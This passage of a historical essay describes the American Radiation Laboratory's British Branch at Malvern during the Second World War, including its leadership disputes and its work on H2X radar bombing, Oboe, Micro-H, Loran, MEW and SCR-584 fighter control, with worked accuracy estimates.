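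Accounts that draw on Guerlac are inconsistent about how many of these people were usually at Malvern. They describe the majority as "perpetually in the field", at air bases in Britain and at the European front. But they also say that the administrators, secretaries, workshop staff and components division, who remained at Malvern, made up between half and two-thirds of the total. That would leave only 33 to 49 of the 99 in the field, which is not a majority. Both statements can be true only if "majority" means most of the scientists and engineers in the airborne, ground and navigation divisions. That seems the likelier meaning, since their work was at the airfields and radar stations.

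On these figures, there were between one and two people at Malvern for every person in the field. Field engineers needed somebody to machine brackets, test components or find spare parts, and much of the branch's effort must have gone into this support.

### Why the branch and TRE worked apart

The planners had chosen Malvern so that American and British radar scientists could work side by side. The Americans could use TRE's experimental airfield at Defford, a few miles away, and learn from TRE's years of experience with the RAF. TRE sometimes bought supplies for them too, because its priority status let it obtain things that were not for sale on the open market.

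Guerlac judged that the scientific partnership was "by no means as intimate as had originally been envisaged", because each laboratory was "predominantly absorbed in its own problems". The two groups still exchanged useful information. Guerlac's judgement is probably sound, since he had no obvious reason to play down cooperation with an ally.

The founding terms made some distance between the branch and TRE likely. The branch had to put American forces first, while TRE worked mainly for the RAF. The two laboratories had also divided the technical work by wavelength. H2X, the Radiation Laboratory's own 3-centimetre bombing radar, took up about half of the branch's effort in its first winter.

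Distance also made contact with the British harder. The first bombers with H2X flew from Alconbury, roughly 90 miles east of Malvern in a straight line, and many other American bomber airfields were even farther away. An engineer who spent his week at one of them would seldom have met his British counterparts, even though their offices were on the same school grounds.

Cooperation was closer when the two sides needed the same equipment. According to Baxter, the branch's "first important job" was working with TRE on Oboe, a British system for guiding bombers from the ground. American bombers were to use Oboe too, so the branch's engineers had to learn it from its developers.

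### Marshall, Archambault and the appointment of Trump

Lauriston Marshall, a physicist from Berkeley, was one of the laboratory's original members and sat on its steering committee. Baxter lists ten members of that committee besides DuBridge, and at least six of them worked in Britain during the war, including Turner, Ridenour and Bainbridge, who had been the first radar liaison man in London. The branch therefore had people near the top of the laboratory who knew British conditions firsthand.

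As director, Marshall spent much of his time in London, where he conducted official business through the OSRD Mission. This brought him into regular contact with Bennett Archambault, who headed the Mission and was also science attaché at the American embassy. Theodore Anderson, the business manager, ran Malvern from day to day. Until then, the laboratory's visitors had relied on the Mission for their introductions in Britain. Now a division of the laboratory had its own director in the country, with complete authority over his staff and direct access to DuBridge.

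The two men soon clashed. In his memoir, Stever calls it a "fierce turf battle" between OSRD and the branch, and above all between their two strong-willed leaders. In his IEEE History Center interview nine years earlier, he had made it sound like a series of minor quarrels over who controlled what. Stever worked for Archambault and says he kept as far out of it as he could, so he may not have known the details. The founding terms had settled who commanded the Americans at Malvern, but probably not who would deal with the British authorities and the American air forces on radar, which two capable organisers could easily fight about.

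Stever gives the dispute as one reason Marshall returned to the United States in January 1944. But the branch got what it wanted on the main issue. Stever soon realised that it would have its own direct contacts and no longer have to go through the Mission's headquarters.

Sam Goudsmit, another physicist from the laboratory, became acting head. He also had a highly secret job as scientific chief of the Alsos Mission, which was trying to find out whether Germany was building an atomic bomb, so he is unlikely to have given the branch his full attention. He and Stever did finish one piece of advisory work that Marshall had begun. They collected the data on the available bombing aids and recommended Oboe to the US Ninth Air Force, which was to attack targets near the planned invasion beaches. The Eighth, which bombed deep inside Germany, would use H2X.

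In February the NDRC's secretary for radar, the electrical engineer John Trump, became director with orders to reorganise and enlarge the branch. He was a good choice to end the quarrel because he had his office at the Radiation Laboratory and served on its steering committee, but was employed by the NDRC. Like the staff of the London Mission, he ultimately worked for Bush. Stever recalled that Trump got on easily with Archambault and that the two sorted matters out together.

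Newcomers still passed through the embassy on arrival, but then went straight to Malvern to start work. Stever gradually moved from radar to missiles and technical intelligence, because the branch and his successor at the Mission, Bill Breazeale, had the radar work under control.

Trump directed the branch until the end of April 1945. Street, the head of the navigation division, took his place for two months in autumn 1944 while Trump visited Cambridge. Trump kept his staff at work on British public holidays, explaining that "holidays are immoral, at least for Americans". The historian Daniel Kevles nonetheless describes him as charming and patient.

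### Edward Bowles and the advisory specialists

When Trump flew to Britain in late February 1944, DuBridge, Ridenour and Edward Bowles travelled with him. Bowles, an electrical engineer from MIT, advised the Secretary of War on radar. He maintained Advisory Specialist Groups, small teams of civilian experts attached to the air forces' headquarters. Before the invasion, he also sent a civilian unit to Eisenhower's headquarters to advise on the best use of radar and countermeasures in the first days of the landings. The unit worked there with British colleagues under the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt.

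The work of Bowles's consultants sometimes overlapped with the branch's. When a bomber group was getting poor results from its radar, for example, an adviser at headquarters and an engineer at an airfield could both reasonably claim the problem. But the two organisations had helped each other from the start. David Griggs, a physicist on Bowles's staff who flew his own aeroplane, had linked both Malvern laboratories to the air force command before any formal liaison existed.

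Bowles doubted that a standing laboratory was the right form of help. He preferred to survey a theatre's needs first and then send specialists to meet them. In September 1944 he confided that he did not expect the branch's staff to get past a purely technical view of the forces' problems. In other words, they would understand what was wrong with a radar but not what a commander was trying to do with it. Ridenour, who came from the laboratory himself, made a similar criticism of technical people.

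There was a good case for surveying first, because a group already in place may look for problems that its familiar equipment can solve, whereas a survey can reveal that the main need is for something else. Other parts of the NDRC had used surveys successfully. In 1943 Shea and Glennan, two leaders of its anti-submarine division, visited the American submarine force in the Pacific and went through their proposed research programme with about thirty commanders and staff officers. The visit helped the division choose which devices to develop for American submarines, and Baxter called it "a landmark" in the division's history.

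Surveys were too slow to keep radars running, though, because the bombers would have flown several more missions by the time Bowles had studied a fault and chosen a specialist. The anti-submarine division followed its own survey with a more permanent group in August 1944, when its New London laboratory opened a branch at Pearl Harbor and attached the staff to the submarine commander's headquarters. It made sense to have both surveys and standing groups, since they did different jobs, but deciding who should direct them in Europe was harder.

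In November 1944 Trump took Ridenour's place as the senior radar member of the Advisory Specialist Group, while remaining director of the branch. This ended the competition between the two lines of authority, because Trump now heard about commanders' problems at headquarters and also controlled the engineers and workshops that could address them. Ridenour left with Bowles to survey the needs of the forces in the Pacific. Marshall, the branch's first director, later led a group in Hawaii that was called an operational research section but consisted mostly of technical specialists like those at Malvern.

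The agreement depended heavily on Trump. He already had ties to the NDRC, the laboratory and the London Mission, and he now also held a post in Bowles's organisation. The two groups remained separate but shared him as a senior official.

### The Advanced Service Base in Paris

By September 1944 the Allied armies had freed most of France, and the American tactical air forces supporting them were advancing too. The Channel now separated a workshop in Malvern from these air forces. That month the branch opened an Advanced Service Base in Paris, in a factory belonging to the Société Française Radioélectrique. The company's director, Maurice Ponte, was a pioneer of French radar and an expert on magnetrons. Goudsmit, who had already set up his Alsos headquarters in the city, had recommended the site.

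At first the base had little more than "a few tools, and a small stockroom". In early 1945 five C-47 transport aircraft flew machine tools and mechanics from Defford to Villacoublay, an airfield outside Paris. Ray Herb ran the base, with H. C. Kendall as his deputy. The winter was severe, and the staff lived in unheated hotel rooms and went for weeks without hot water. According to Guerlac, the Army's liquor ration helped them considerably in coping with the weather.

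ABL-15 shared the base, although its staff at first expected to have little to do on the Continent unless the Eighth Air Force moved its headquarters there from England. The move was more urgent for the British Branch. The Paris workshops repaired and maintained equipment for projects across the Continent, and the base was the headquarters for branch staff permanently assigned to the tactical air forces. These men worked close behind the front and, Baxter wrote, were "frequently under fire".

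## What did the branch's staff do for bombing and navigation?

The Paris base opened almost a year after the branch did. During its first winter the branch worked mainly in England, where cloud was the biggest problem. The US Eighth Air Force bombed by day because its crews had to see the ground to aim at particular factories. In September 1943 forecasters expected a break in the weather over some German targets on twelve days. The bombers completed missions to Germany on only two of them, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the service's official history. Baxter writes that in earlier winters the Eighth could fly no more than one or two days a month.

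The British had H2S, a radar for bombing through cloud, but could not make enough sets for their own aircraft, and the Americans had trouble using it at the altitudes they flew. David Griggs, the physicist on Bowles's staff, took part in a survey of what Britain could supply. The Radiation Laboratory then agreed to deliver an American version, H2X, by September.

### How H2X drew the ground

A rotating antenna under the aircraft swept a beam of 3-centimetre pulses over the ground, and the echoes formed a map on a round screen. The sea and wide rivers looked dark because smooth water reflects pulses away from the aircraft. Open land looked lighter because it scatters some of each pulse back. Towns were brightest because walls and roofs return strong echoes. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Blind Bombing* reproduces a screen on which the Dutch coast south-west of Rotterdam appears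 in white.

A navigator could match a coastline like that to a chart fairly easily. A single factory inside a city was much harder to find, partly because of the width of the beam. By the rule λ/*D*, a 3-centimetre set with a 30-inch antenna has a beam about 0.04 radians wide. Ten miles from the aircraft, the beam is 0.4 miles wide, and buildings side by side within that width merge into one patch of light. A 10-centimetre set with the same antenna would blur everything within 1.3 miles. The 3-centimetre set was a real improvement, but it still showed a city as a bright shape with few details.

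As a bomber approached the point where it should drop its bombs, the crew also had to correct the distances in the radar picture. Radar measures the straight-line distance *s* to an object rather than the distance *d* along the ground. From a height *h*, *s* = √(*d*² + *h*²). For a bomber at 20,000 feet (3.8 miles), a dock 3 miles ahead is 4.8 miles from the antenna, and a dock directly underneath is 3.8 miles away.

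The first H2X navigators had little practice at any of this. They trained in England during October 1943 and wanted more simulated missions over the countryside. But bad weather had already arrived, and their commanders ordered them to finish their training on raids over Germany, each leading about sixty bombers. On the first H2X raid the bombers dropped an average of 2.6 tons each, so a navigator who mistook one bright patch for another could put about 150 tons of bombs in the wrong place.

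### Twelve bombers and twenty sets

The laboratory built twenty H2X radar sets by hand in a crash program while engineers at the manufacturer, Philco, were still preparing the factory version. Twelve went into B-17 bombers and the rest served as spares. The aircraft reached Alconbury around the beginning of October and joined the 482nd Bombardment Group, whose radar-equipped "pathfinders" led formations from other groups. According to Guerlac, the two laboratory men who came with them were there to keep the sets working as much of the time as possible.

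The other bombers had no radar of this kind, so they depended heavily on each pathfinder. Four aircraft with British H2S led the Eighth's first radar raid, against Emden on 27 September. Two of their radars had failed by the time they neared the target, which left one working set for each division of bombers.

The Eighth bombed Emden again on 2 October and learned more about how to use pathfinders. Over the two raids, four large formations dropped their bombs directly on a pathfinder's signal. Three of them missed by an average of half a mile to a mile. Formations that aimed at the pathfinder's marker flares missed by more than five miles on average, partly because wind blew the smoke away. The obvious remedy was to give every bomber group its own pathfinder, but there were far too few sets.

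Factory-built H2X sets began to reach Britain only in February 1944. Until then, the same dozen B-17s, with handmade radars and overworked crews, led the raids. An engineer who repaired one broken set therefore restored a twelfth of the H2X force. In mid-January General Spaatz wrote that "a few H2X planes now" would help more than "several hundred in six months".

Besides repairing H2X sets, the branch's staff built a trainer, on which navigators could practise without flying to Germany, and developed a prototype camera to photograph the radar screen, according to Guerlac. An instructor could use a photograph to compare what a navigator had seen with a map of the same place, and other crews could study how a target looked on radar before they flew there.

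Crews badly needed photographs of the radar screen because nobody had radar maps of Germany. From May 1944 the Eighth Air Force sent Mosquito aircraft with H2X radar over Germany at night to take these photographs. The flights were dangerous and unreliable. The radar overloaded the Mosquito's electrical system, and some sets exploded.

MIT designed the radar, but the branch built the trainer and the camera in England, where its engineers could see the crews' difficulties. Both helped with reading the radar picture, which suggests the engineers had recognised that better electronics alone would not make bombing accurate.

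The air force's own analysts also tried to find out how much of the error came from the equipment. *The Oxford Experiment in H2X Radar Bombing* describes how G. B. Price, the H2X specialist in the Eighth's operational research section, had two combat crews make simulated bombing runs on two targets in Oxford. This let him study the radar and the people reading it without the strain of combat.

By spring, a few visiting engineers could no longer handle the work. Baxter records that 191 H2X aircraft took off on missions in March 1944 and 181 reached their targets. A school in England was eventually training 75 operators a month.

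### How many missions H2X led

The original dozen sets reportedly led 90 per cent of American bombing missions by the end of 1943. That figure cannot be true of all American bombers in Europe, because the Fifteenth Air Force in Italy had no serious radar-bombing programme until spring 1944. It also looks too high for the Eighth Air Force alone.

A later volume of *The Army Air Forces in World War II* lists nine attacks on German targets in November and two on Norway, where the crews could see the ground. Aircraft with Oboe rather than H2X led the raids of 5 and 7 November. Aircraft with H2X therefore led at most seven of the eleven attacks, or 64 per cent, and any raids on other countries would lower that share. Between 4 January and 15 February 1944 the Eighth flew combat missions on 21 days and bombed entirely by sight on six of them, so it used radar of any kind on at most 71 per cent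 of those days.

The share may have been higher for a few weeks in December. The 90 per cent figure may also refer only to raids on Germany or to raids through cloud, and it is plausible for either. Baxter counts fifteen large H2X missions in the two months after the first, so a dozen aircraft certainly led much of the winter's bombing of Germany.

### How accurate the bombing was

On the first H2X mission, on 3 November 1943, nine aircraft with H2X and two with H2S led 539 bombers to the port of Wilhelmshaven. The bombers dropped more than 1,400 tons of bombs through solid cloud and hit the dock area, which eight visual raids had missed. The cloud and a strong fighter escort protected the crews. The American Air Museum's *VIII Bomber Command 119* gives losses of 7 out of 566 bombers sent, or 1.2 per cent, compared with 7.6 per cent in October.

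The official history attributed this raid's accuracy largely to beginner's luck. A British assessment found that the raid had probably delayed submarine production by no more than a week. Later raids were much less accurate, and the average circular error of H2X, the typical distance between a bomb and its aiming point, was about 2 miles.

A simple calculation gives an idea of what a 2-mile error meant for a factory. Suppose that the errors along the bomber's path and across it each follow a normal, or bell-shaped, curve. Suppose also that the two errors are independent, that they have the same standard deviation σ, and that the bombs are centred on the aiming point. The share of bombs that land within a distance *R* is then

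*P* = 1 − exp(−*R*²/2σ²),

where exp(*x*) means e to the power *x*. The Eighth measured its accuracy by the share of bombs within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, so *R* is 1,000 feet. Two miles is 10,560 feet, but the value of σ depends on which kind of average the 2 miles is.

- If it is a median *m*, half of the bombs fall within 2 miles, and the formula becomes *P* = 1 − 2^(−*R*²/*m*²). The result is 0.62 per cent.
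- If it is an arithmetic mean μ, then σ = μ√(2/π), and *P* = 1 − exp(−π*R*²/4μ²). The result is 0.70 per cent.

In 1942, American air planners had used the median as the average error. The bomb pattern in *AWPD 42 Tab C*, a planning document for attacks on German targets, has an "average circular error" of 1,000 feet and puts exactly half of its 1,728 bombs inside the inner circle. If the H2X figure followed the same convention, about 6 bombs in every 1,000 would have landed within 1,000 feet. In October 1943, the Eighth's bombers as a whole put 27.2 per cent of their bombs within that distance, about forty times the share.

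Even 6 in 1,000 was probably optimistic. The official history gives results for 151 formations that relied on radar, mostly H2X, between 15 October and 15 December. Only 6 dropped their bombs within a mile of the aiming point, 17 within two miles and 30 within five. The table compares these results with the two ideal curves.

| Distance from aiming point | Ideal curve, median 2 miles | Ideal curve, mean 2 miles | All 151 formations | The 30 formations within five miles |
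|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 mile | 16% | 18% | 4% | 20% |
| Within 2 miles | 50% | 54% | 11% | 57% |
| Within 5 miles | 99% | 99% | 20% | 100% |

The curves fit the 30 formations in the last column quite well, so the 2-mile figure may describe only the formations that found roughly the right place. Some of the other 121 may have been more accurate than the count suggests, because most of the targets were ports and the count omits the many bombs that fell in water. But others probably bombed the wrong place, and a bell curve centred on the target doesn't account for that kind of mistake. If all 121 missed the 1,000-foot circle, the share of bombs inside it falls to about one in 700 or 800.

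Visual bombing also had more wild misses than the ideal curve allows. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives an average circular error of 1,200 feet for 1943. That should have put at least 38 per cent of bombs within 1,000 feet, but the magazine reports that only 16 per cent fell there. The bombs from one formation tended to land together, so one raid might put dozens on a factory and the next several none. The formula can therefore only estimate an average over many raids.

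General Jimmy Doolittle, who took command of the Eighth in January 1944, did not want to wait for better radar and said he was ready to use "100 planes to do a 10 plane job". This was far too optimistic for hitting a factory. On the ideal curve, it would have taken about 400 aircraft with H2X to put as many bombs within 1,000 feet of the target as ten aircraft did at the October 1943 standard. A whole city was a much easier target, since roughly half of the bombs would fall within 2 miles of its centre.

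Bombing by radar could still damage a very large plant. On 7 January 1944 the Eighth Air Force dropped 279.5 tons of high explosive over Ludwigshafen. Only 36 tons, about 13 per cent, hit the I. G. Farben chemical works, but the works produced no methanol for the rest of the month.

### The people in the cities below

In practice, most H2X raids were attacks on cities. The aiming point might be a shipyard, but a bomb that missed by two miles could easily hit a house, a school or a crowded shelter. These raids killed and injured people who had nothing to do with the shipyard, including children, and destroyed the homes of many others.

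The commanders knew they were giving up precision. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, some American planners saw the radar campaign as a temporary shift to the British method of devastating industrial districts. They expected it to lower morale and force Germany to spend labour on clearing and rebuilding. The Eighth was stricter in occupied countries, where policy barred indiscriminate bombing, so when 84 bombers found the Norwegian port of Bergen hidden by cloud in July 1943, they did not attack.

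The Eighth Air Force attacked Bremen more heavily than any other city in late 1943, with six raids between 13 November and 20 December. In the period the official history analysed, no high explosives fell within two miles of the aiming point there. On 29 January 1944 more than 500 aircraft bombed Frankfurt by radar.

According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey totals that Baxter quotes, bombing killed 305,000 people in Germany, wounded 780,000 and left 7.5 million homeless. These totals cover all Allied bombing, including British night raids and American raids in clear weather, so they do not show how many people the H2X raids killed. The raids through cloud depended on radars that the branch's engineers had kept working.

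### Oboe

H2X required a navigator to interpret a picture. Oboe, which TRE had developed, instead relied on two distance measurements made by operators on the ground.

A ground station in England sent a pulse to the bomber, and a device on board sent one back. After subtracting the device's delay, the operators could calculate the bomber's distance as *ct*/2. The pilot flew an arc at a constant distance from this station that would carry the bombs to the target. A second station measured how far along the arc he had come and signalled when to release them.

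This could be very accurate, because a timing error of a tenth of a millionth of a second changes the measured distance by only 15 metres. If the lines from the two stations meet at an angle θ, an error δ in the second station's distance moves the release point by about δ/sin θ along the arc. For stations 100 miles apart and a target 200 miles from each, θ is 29 degrees, so an error of 15 metres becomes 31 metres. Baxter says operators could place a bomber over the Ruhr to within yards, often more accurately than its own crew could.

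Oboe's range was limited because its pulses travelled almost in a straight line, so the curve of the Earth eventually hid the aircraft from the stations. The maximum range is roughly √(2*R*ₑ*h*), where *h* is the aircraft's height and *R*ₑ is about 5,300 miles, which is the Earth's radius plus a third to allow for the atmosphere bending the pulses. At 20,000 feet this is 200 miles, and *The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives the same limit. That was enough to reach the Ruhr but not most of Germany.

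The British also had few Oboe sets and feared that the Germans would capture one from a slow bomber, so they preferred to use Oboe at night in their own fast Mosquitoes. The Eighth tried Oboe in November 1943 but had so many technical difficulties that its commanders became reluctant to use it again.

Oboe suited the Ninth Air Force better, since many of its targets were in northern France, well within range. According to Guerlac, the branch supervised the installation of Oboe in the Ninth's B-26 and A-20 bombers and trained eighteen crews. Its engineers also maintained the equipment until summer 1944, when the air force could do this without them.

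The transmitters in the ground stations for Oboe, which TRE had invented, then proved too weak for consistent results in operations. The branch proposed using the SCR-584, an American gun-aiming radar that the laboratory had already designed, as a new ground station. Cambridge sent modification kits, and the two groups hurriedly converted eight sets.

### Micro-H

In spring 1944 the Eighth wanted similar precision against tactical targets, such as those that affected the ground fighting. The branch improvised a system called Micro-H from equipment already in Britain. The system combined the pathfinders' H2X sets with ground radar beacons that answered pulses from an aircraft's radar.

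The geometry was much the same as Oboe's, but the aircraft did the measuring. A navigator sent out pulses with H2X and timed the replies from two beacons whose positions he knew. Each reply gave the aircraft's distance from that beacon, placing it somewhere on a circle around the beacon. The aircraft could follow one circle and drop its bombs when its distance from the second beacon reached a value the crew had calculated before take-off. The navigator no longer had to decide which bright patch was the target, because he measured distances to two clear signals.

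Any aircraft with H2X could use Micro-H without modification, so the Eighth did not have to wait for a factory to build a new radar. But the beacons had to be above the aircraft's horizon, as Oboe's stations did, so beacons in England could not guide a bomber deep into Germany. Some officers doubted at first that Micro-H would work.

Of the branch's work on bombing, Micro-H probably owed the most to the people in the field. MIT had designed the H2X set, but the branch in England was well placed to combine it with other equipment to make Micro-H, because its staff knew which aircraft already carried H2X, what else was available nearby and what the Eighth Air Force now needed to hit.

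### Loran over Germany

Bombers also had to find their way across Germany and back. The British used Gee, which compared the arrival times of pulses from ground stations, but its signals barely reached the Ruhr. The RAF pressed for Loran, the laboratory's long-range system, because it could cover Germany almost as far as the Eastern Front.

The branch installed a European chain of "sky-wave synchronized" Loran stations. Ordinary Loran stations stayed synchronized using each other's signals, which traveled along the Earth's surface, and this limited how far apart they could be. The new stations used signals that bounced off the ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged air high above the ground. These signals carried much farther at night, so the stations could be farther apart and cover a larger area.

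The longer range came with some loss of accuracy, because the height of the reflecting layer varies. If the Earth were flat, a signal reflected from a layer 100 kilometres up would travel 1,020 kilometres between two points 1,000 kilometres apart. If the layer rose by 5 kilometres, the path would grow by 2 kilometres and the signal would arrive nearly 7 millionths of a second later. Errors of that size were acceptable for guiding a bomber to a distant city but much too large for hitting a factory.

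The Allies had to settle a diplomatic dispute over radio frequencies before the stations could go on the air. The chain began regular service on 7 September 1944 and transmitted every night from then on.

The branch had to turn a Loran design from Cambridge, Massachusetts, into working stations in Europe for an air force that was already flying over Germany and needed longer range. The RAF used the Loran chain on about 22,000 bombing sorties, and accounts of the system give it much of the credit for making the last British raids on Berlin possible. The number of sorties shows that the RAF relied on Loran heavily, but not how many bombers would have lost their way without it, since they also carried other navigation aids.

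## How did radars built for defence come to direct attacking aircraft?

H2X and Loran did roughly the jobs their designers had intended, but two of the laboratory's ground radars were also used for a different one. The laboratory's engineers had designed Microwave Early Warning (MEW) to detect approaching enemy bombers, and the SCR-584 to aim anti-aircraft guns at them. By late 1944 American controllers in Europe were using both to guide their own fighters and fighter-bombers into attacks.

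### What MEW could see

The laboratory was working on MEW by June 1942. Stever credits the idea to Luis Alvarez, the physicist behind ground-controlled approach. According to AirVectors, a complete set weighed about 60 tonnes, and the laboratory built the first six by hand, which makes MEW a crash set.

The radar's beam was narrow from side to side, so it could separate aircraft flying close together, and tall enough to detect them at most heights as the antenna turned. Because the beam was tall, an echo gave an aircraft's distance and bearing but not its height.

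MEW was powerful enough to detect a single aircraft out to the horizon, so the curve of the Earth limited its range. The formula used earlier for Oboe, √(2*R*ₑ*h*), gives 220 miles for an aircraft at about 24,000 feet. *Microwave Early Warning (MEW) Radar and the 8th Fighter Control Center*, an unsigned history of one unit that used the radar, gives the same range. An aircraft at 1,000 feet would drop below the horizon at about 45 miles, unless the radar stood on high ground.

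### From reporting aircraft to controlling them

In a conventional warning system, radar operators sent their plots to a filter room rather than speaking to pilots themselves. *Radar Operations & Training Information*, a page for radar veterans, explains that the staff there analysed reports from several stations and other sources, identified the aircraft and passed the results to an operations room. This took time, and a fighter at 250 miles an hour covers more than eight miles in two minutes. A plot that old was still useful as a warning but of little use for steering one formation towards another.

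Milton Chaffee and A. G. Bagg of the Radiation Laboratory surveyed the British stations that directed fighters. They concluded that MEW should control Allied aircraft on the offensive as well as report enemy aircraft. The controllers had to sit at the radar's own screens and have radios that reached the pilots.

The screens had to show both the whole battle and its details. Some were round maps covering every direction, while others, called B-scopes, showed aircraft on a rectangular grid. A controller could follow the general movement on a map screen, then pick out one group and track it closely on a B-scope.

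The survey's conclusion would have been hard to reach in Cambridge, even if it seems obvious in hindsight, because the laboratory there had a radar with a range of 200 miles but no fighters to direct. The British had been guiding fighters by radar since the Battle of Britain in 1940, and their stations showed what a controller needed to know and how quickly.

### Start Point and D-Day

The British Branch supervised the installation of the first MEW in Britain on Start Point, a headland in Devon. According to AirVectors, the set was operating by January 1944, but Stever, who helped arrange the site, says the team installed it in February. It became fully operational in late March. The Ninth Air Force managed it, but it served all the Allied air forces.

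Baxter writes that the station coped with the traffic of the Normandy invasion, though some people had doubted beforehand that one station could. On D-Day, operators passed what they saw on their screens to a large glass plotting board that showed the complete operations, and the station guided fighter and bomber sweeps into and around the invasion area.

"Complete" needs some qualification. Omaha Beach is about 135 miles from Start Point. By the horizon formula, the radar could not have detected aircraft there below roughly 7,000 to 9,000 feet, depending on antenna height. It would have missed low-flying fighter-bombers over the beaches, which was a good reason to take a MEW across the Channel.

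### Escorting the Eighth Air Force's bombers

The Eighth Air Force obtained another of the hand-built sets and put it at Greyfriars, near Dunwich on the Suffolk coast. The first staff arrived on 1 May 1944, and the station became operational on 13 June. The Eighth had no unit trained for the work, so it moved in a signal company to run the site and borrowed specialists from its fighter groups. Some of them trained at Start Point.

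They mainly helped the fighters that escorted the bombers. Six or seven groups of fighters might take off during one mission, each to meet the bombers at a different point on the route. A bomber carried a full-time navigator, but a fighter pilot had to navigate alone, with no map table and only the figures that fitted on the back of one hand. If the bombers changed course because of the wind, the escort could reach the planned meeting point and find no bombers there.

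The Eighth had already tried British ground radar that used a longer wavelength. It helped a lot, but its range was too short and it could not separate neighbouring aircraft well enough. With MEW, according to the Joint Board, controllers could direct fighters to a point at least 200 miles beyond the British coast, which cut the pilots' own navigation nearly in half. Berlin is about 500 miles from Dunwich, so the reduction was closer to 40 per cent on the longest missions. Controllers also talked damaged bombers home and could send rescue aircraft to the exact spot where one came down in the sea.

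Other units soon wanted the set. One MEW was helping to defend England against V-1 flying bombs, a job much closer to the radar's original purpose, and others were controlling fighter-bombers in France. The Eighth, from its commanding general down, resisted every attempt to take its set away. This resistance is better evidence of the radar's usefulness than a letter of praise, because the Eighth held out against commands that had strong claims to the set.

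In November the Eighth moved its MEW to Eys, in the Dutch province of Limburg. The unit travelled in 65 vehicles and was working again on 23 November, five days after it arrived. The Joint Board wrote that the radar could now command the air as far as Berlin. This must be an exaggeration, because Berlin is about 340 miles from Eys, and an aircraft there would have had to fly well above 40,000 feet to appear over the horizon. In its own history, the unit also claims that a range of 200 miles covered all of Germany, but later admits that tracking aircraft deep inside the country became difficult as the front moved east.

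Still, the new site brought much of western Germany within radar range. Controllers could sometimes see German fighters take off and assemble, and send escorts to meet them before they reached the bombers. The Joint Board noted that the Eighth had not made full use of this ability before Germany collapsed.

### A radar in seventeen vehicles

The 60-tonne MEW radar suited a headland in Devon, but the air commands supporting the armies in France needed a radar that could follow the front. Major General Elwood Quesada, who led IX Tactical Air Command, recalled that "so many tried to discourage our efforts" by saying that nobody could make MEW mobile.

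The British Branch helped to rebuild a complete MEW installation to fit into seventeen vehicles. AirVectors gives only eight trucks, perhaps because its figure leaves out the control rooms and communications. Even on wheels, the set took 150 soldiers three days to pack up and move. By Stever's account, a MEW was directing fighters from Omaha Beach six days after the landings. The engineers must therefore have started the conversion well before D-Day showed how the fixed set would perform in a large battle.

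According to William Freienmuth, a veteran quoted in *Radar Operations & Training Information*, each air warning battalion in Europe came to have three forward director posts, where controllers sent fighter-bombers to their targets and helped lost pilots home. One post in each battalion had a MEW and the other two used British radars.

### How SCR-584 followed an aircraft

MEW could monitor hundreds of aircraft but could not locate any of them very precisely, while SCR-584 followed one target at a time with far greater precision. SCR-584 filled a large trailer, had its antenna on the roof, and automatically kept the antenna pointed at the target.

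The Science Museum Group's *Aerial assembly and pedestal from SCR 584 tracking radar, c.1944* explains the method. The beam pointed slightly to one side of the antenna's axis, and a motor spun it around that axis, tracing a narrow cone. The echo stayed steady if the target lay exactly on the axis, because the beam was equally far from it all the way round. If the target was a little to the right, the echo grew stronger each time the beam swung right and weaker when it swung left.

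For a small error, the strength of the echo at time *t* is approximately

*S* = *S*₀[1 + *k*ε cos(ω*t* − φ)].

Here *S*₀ is the average strength, ε is the angle between the target and the axis, φ is the direction of the error, ω is how fast the beam spins, and *k* depends on the beam's shape. The size of the variation shows how far off target the antenna is, and its timing shows in which direction. Motors turned the antenna until the variation disappeared, and kept correcting its aim as the aircraft moved.

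The radar also measured the distance *r* to the target. Since the antenna tilted up towards the target, its angle of elevation α could be used to find the target's height, which MEW did not measure. At short range, the height was about *r* sin α.

Gunners needed all of these figures because a shell took so long to arrive. In the Joint Board's example, a shell takes twenty seconds to reach an aircraft five miles above the guns. At 250 miles an hour the aircraft flies 1.4 miles in that time, so the gunners had to aim well ahead of it and needed a very accurate track to work out where.

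### Talking a pilot onto a target

The SCR-584 could track an enemy bomber accurately enough for guns to hit it, so a controller could also use it to guide a friendly aircraft to a chosen place. Suppose a map shows an enemy gun battery 20 miles due east of the radar, and the radar shows the friendly aircraft 20 miles away, two degrees north of east. The aircraft is about 0.7 miles north of the battery, so the controller can radio the pilot to turn south.

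Fighter-bomber pilots had difficulty seeing their targets, which were camouflaged guns, tanks under trees and hidden pillboxes. The view downwards from the cockpit was poor even in good weather. Most pilots flew alone in aircraft that could carry little radar equipment, and none had time to interpret a complicated screen. With SCR-584, somebody on the ground read the screen and the pilot only had to follow spoken instructions. The pilot could begin a dive at the right point before seeing the target, and then aim by eye.

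A controller could also direct level bombing from above the clouds. If air resistance is ignored, a bomb released at 10,000 feet from an aircraft flying at 250 miles an hour takes about 25 seconds to fall and travels forward about 1.7 miles. The controller had to choose a release point that far short of the target. If the pilot released one second late, the bomb would land about 370 feet past the target. According to Baxter, the controller could also release the bombs automatically from the ground, which removed the delay caused by the pilot's reaction time.

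The radar was already accurate enough for all this. According to the Joint Board, the difficult part was presenting the radar's measurements to the controller in a convenient form and developing a way for the controller and pilot to work together. The British Branch modified the radar, and the RAF helped work out the tactics.

On 25 June 1944 the developers demonstrated the result. A controller counted down over the radio, and Typhoons, British fighter-bombers, dived on a target at the end of the count while observers listened over a loudspeaker. The first operational system reached Normandy two weeks later, an exceptionally short time after the demonstration. That date is consistent with *SCR-584 radar*, an encyclopedia-style article, which says one American fighter-bomber group used the set at the front between 14 July and 27 October. The demonstration did not measure the system's accuracy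 in combat.

Accounts differ on whose idea this was. The Joint Board credits the tactical air commands with the modification. Until two months before D-Day they had planned to use British radar, mainly to intercept enemy aircraft, but the staff of IX Tactical Air Command wanted radar to do more than that. They knew that in Italy the Twelfth Air Force had blocked German supply routes by day, but traffic had resumed at night and in bad weather. Other accounts credit the British Branch with the techniques. Both may be right, since the officers knew which attacks kept failing and the engineers knew what the radar could measure.

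The system was ready by September, just as the Allied advance halted and the weather got worse. Controllers used it to guide photographic aircraft over their assigned areas and to keep pilots from attacking their own side. They also found bombing missions for night fighters that had few German aircraft left to chase.

### Did radar guide fighters to Patton's tanks?

One story from October 1944 is often cited as proof of what the new methods could do. Cloud and rain had grounded most Allied fighters, and German forces were driving back part of General George Patton's tank force. Radar operators on the ground guided two squadrons of volunteers to the battle. The fighters broke through the cloud, caught German tanks in the open and destroyed at least six, and the rest fled.

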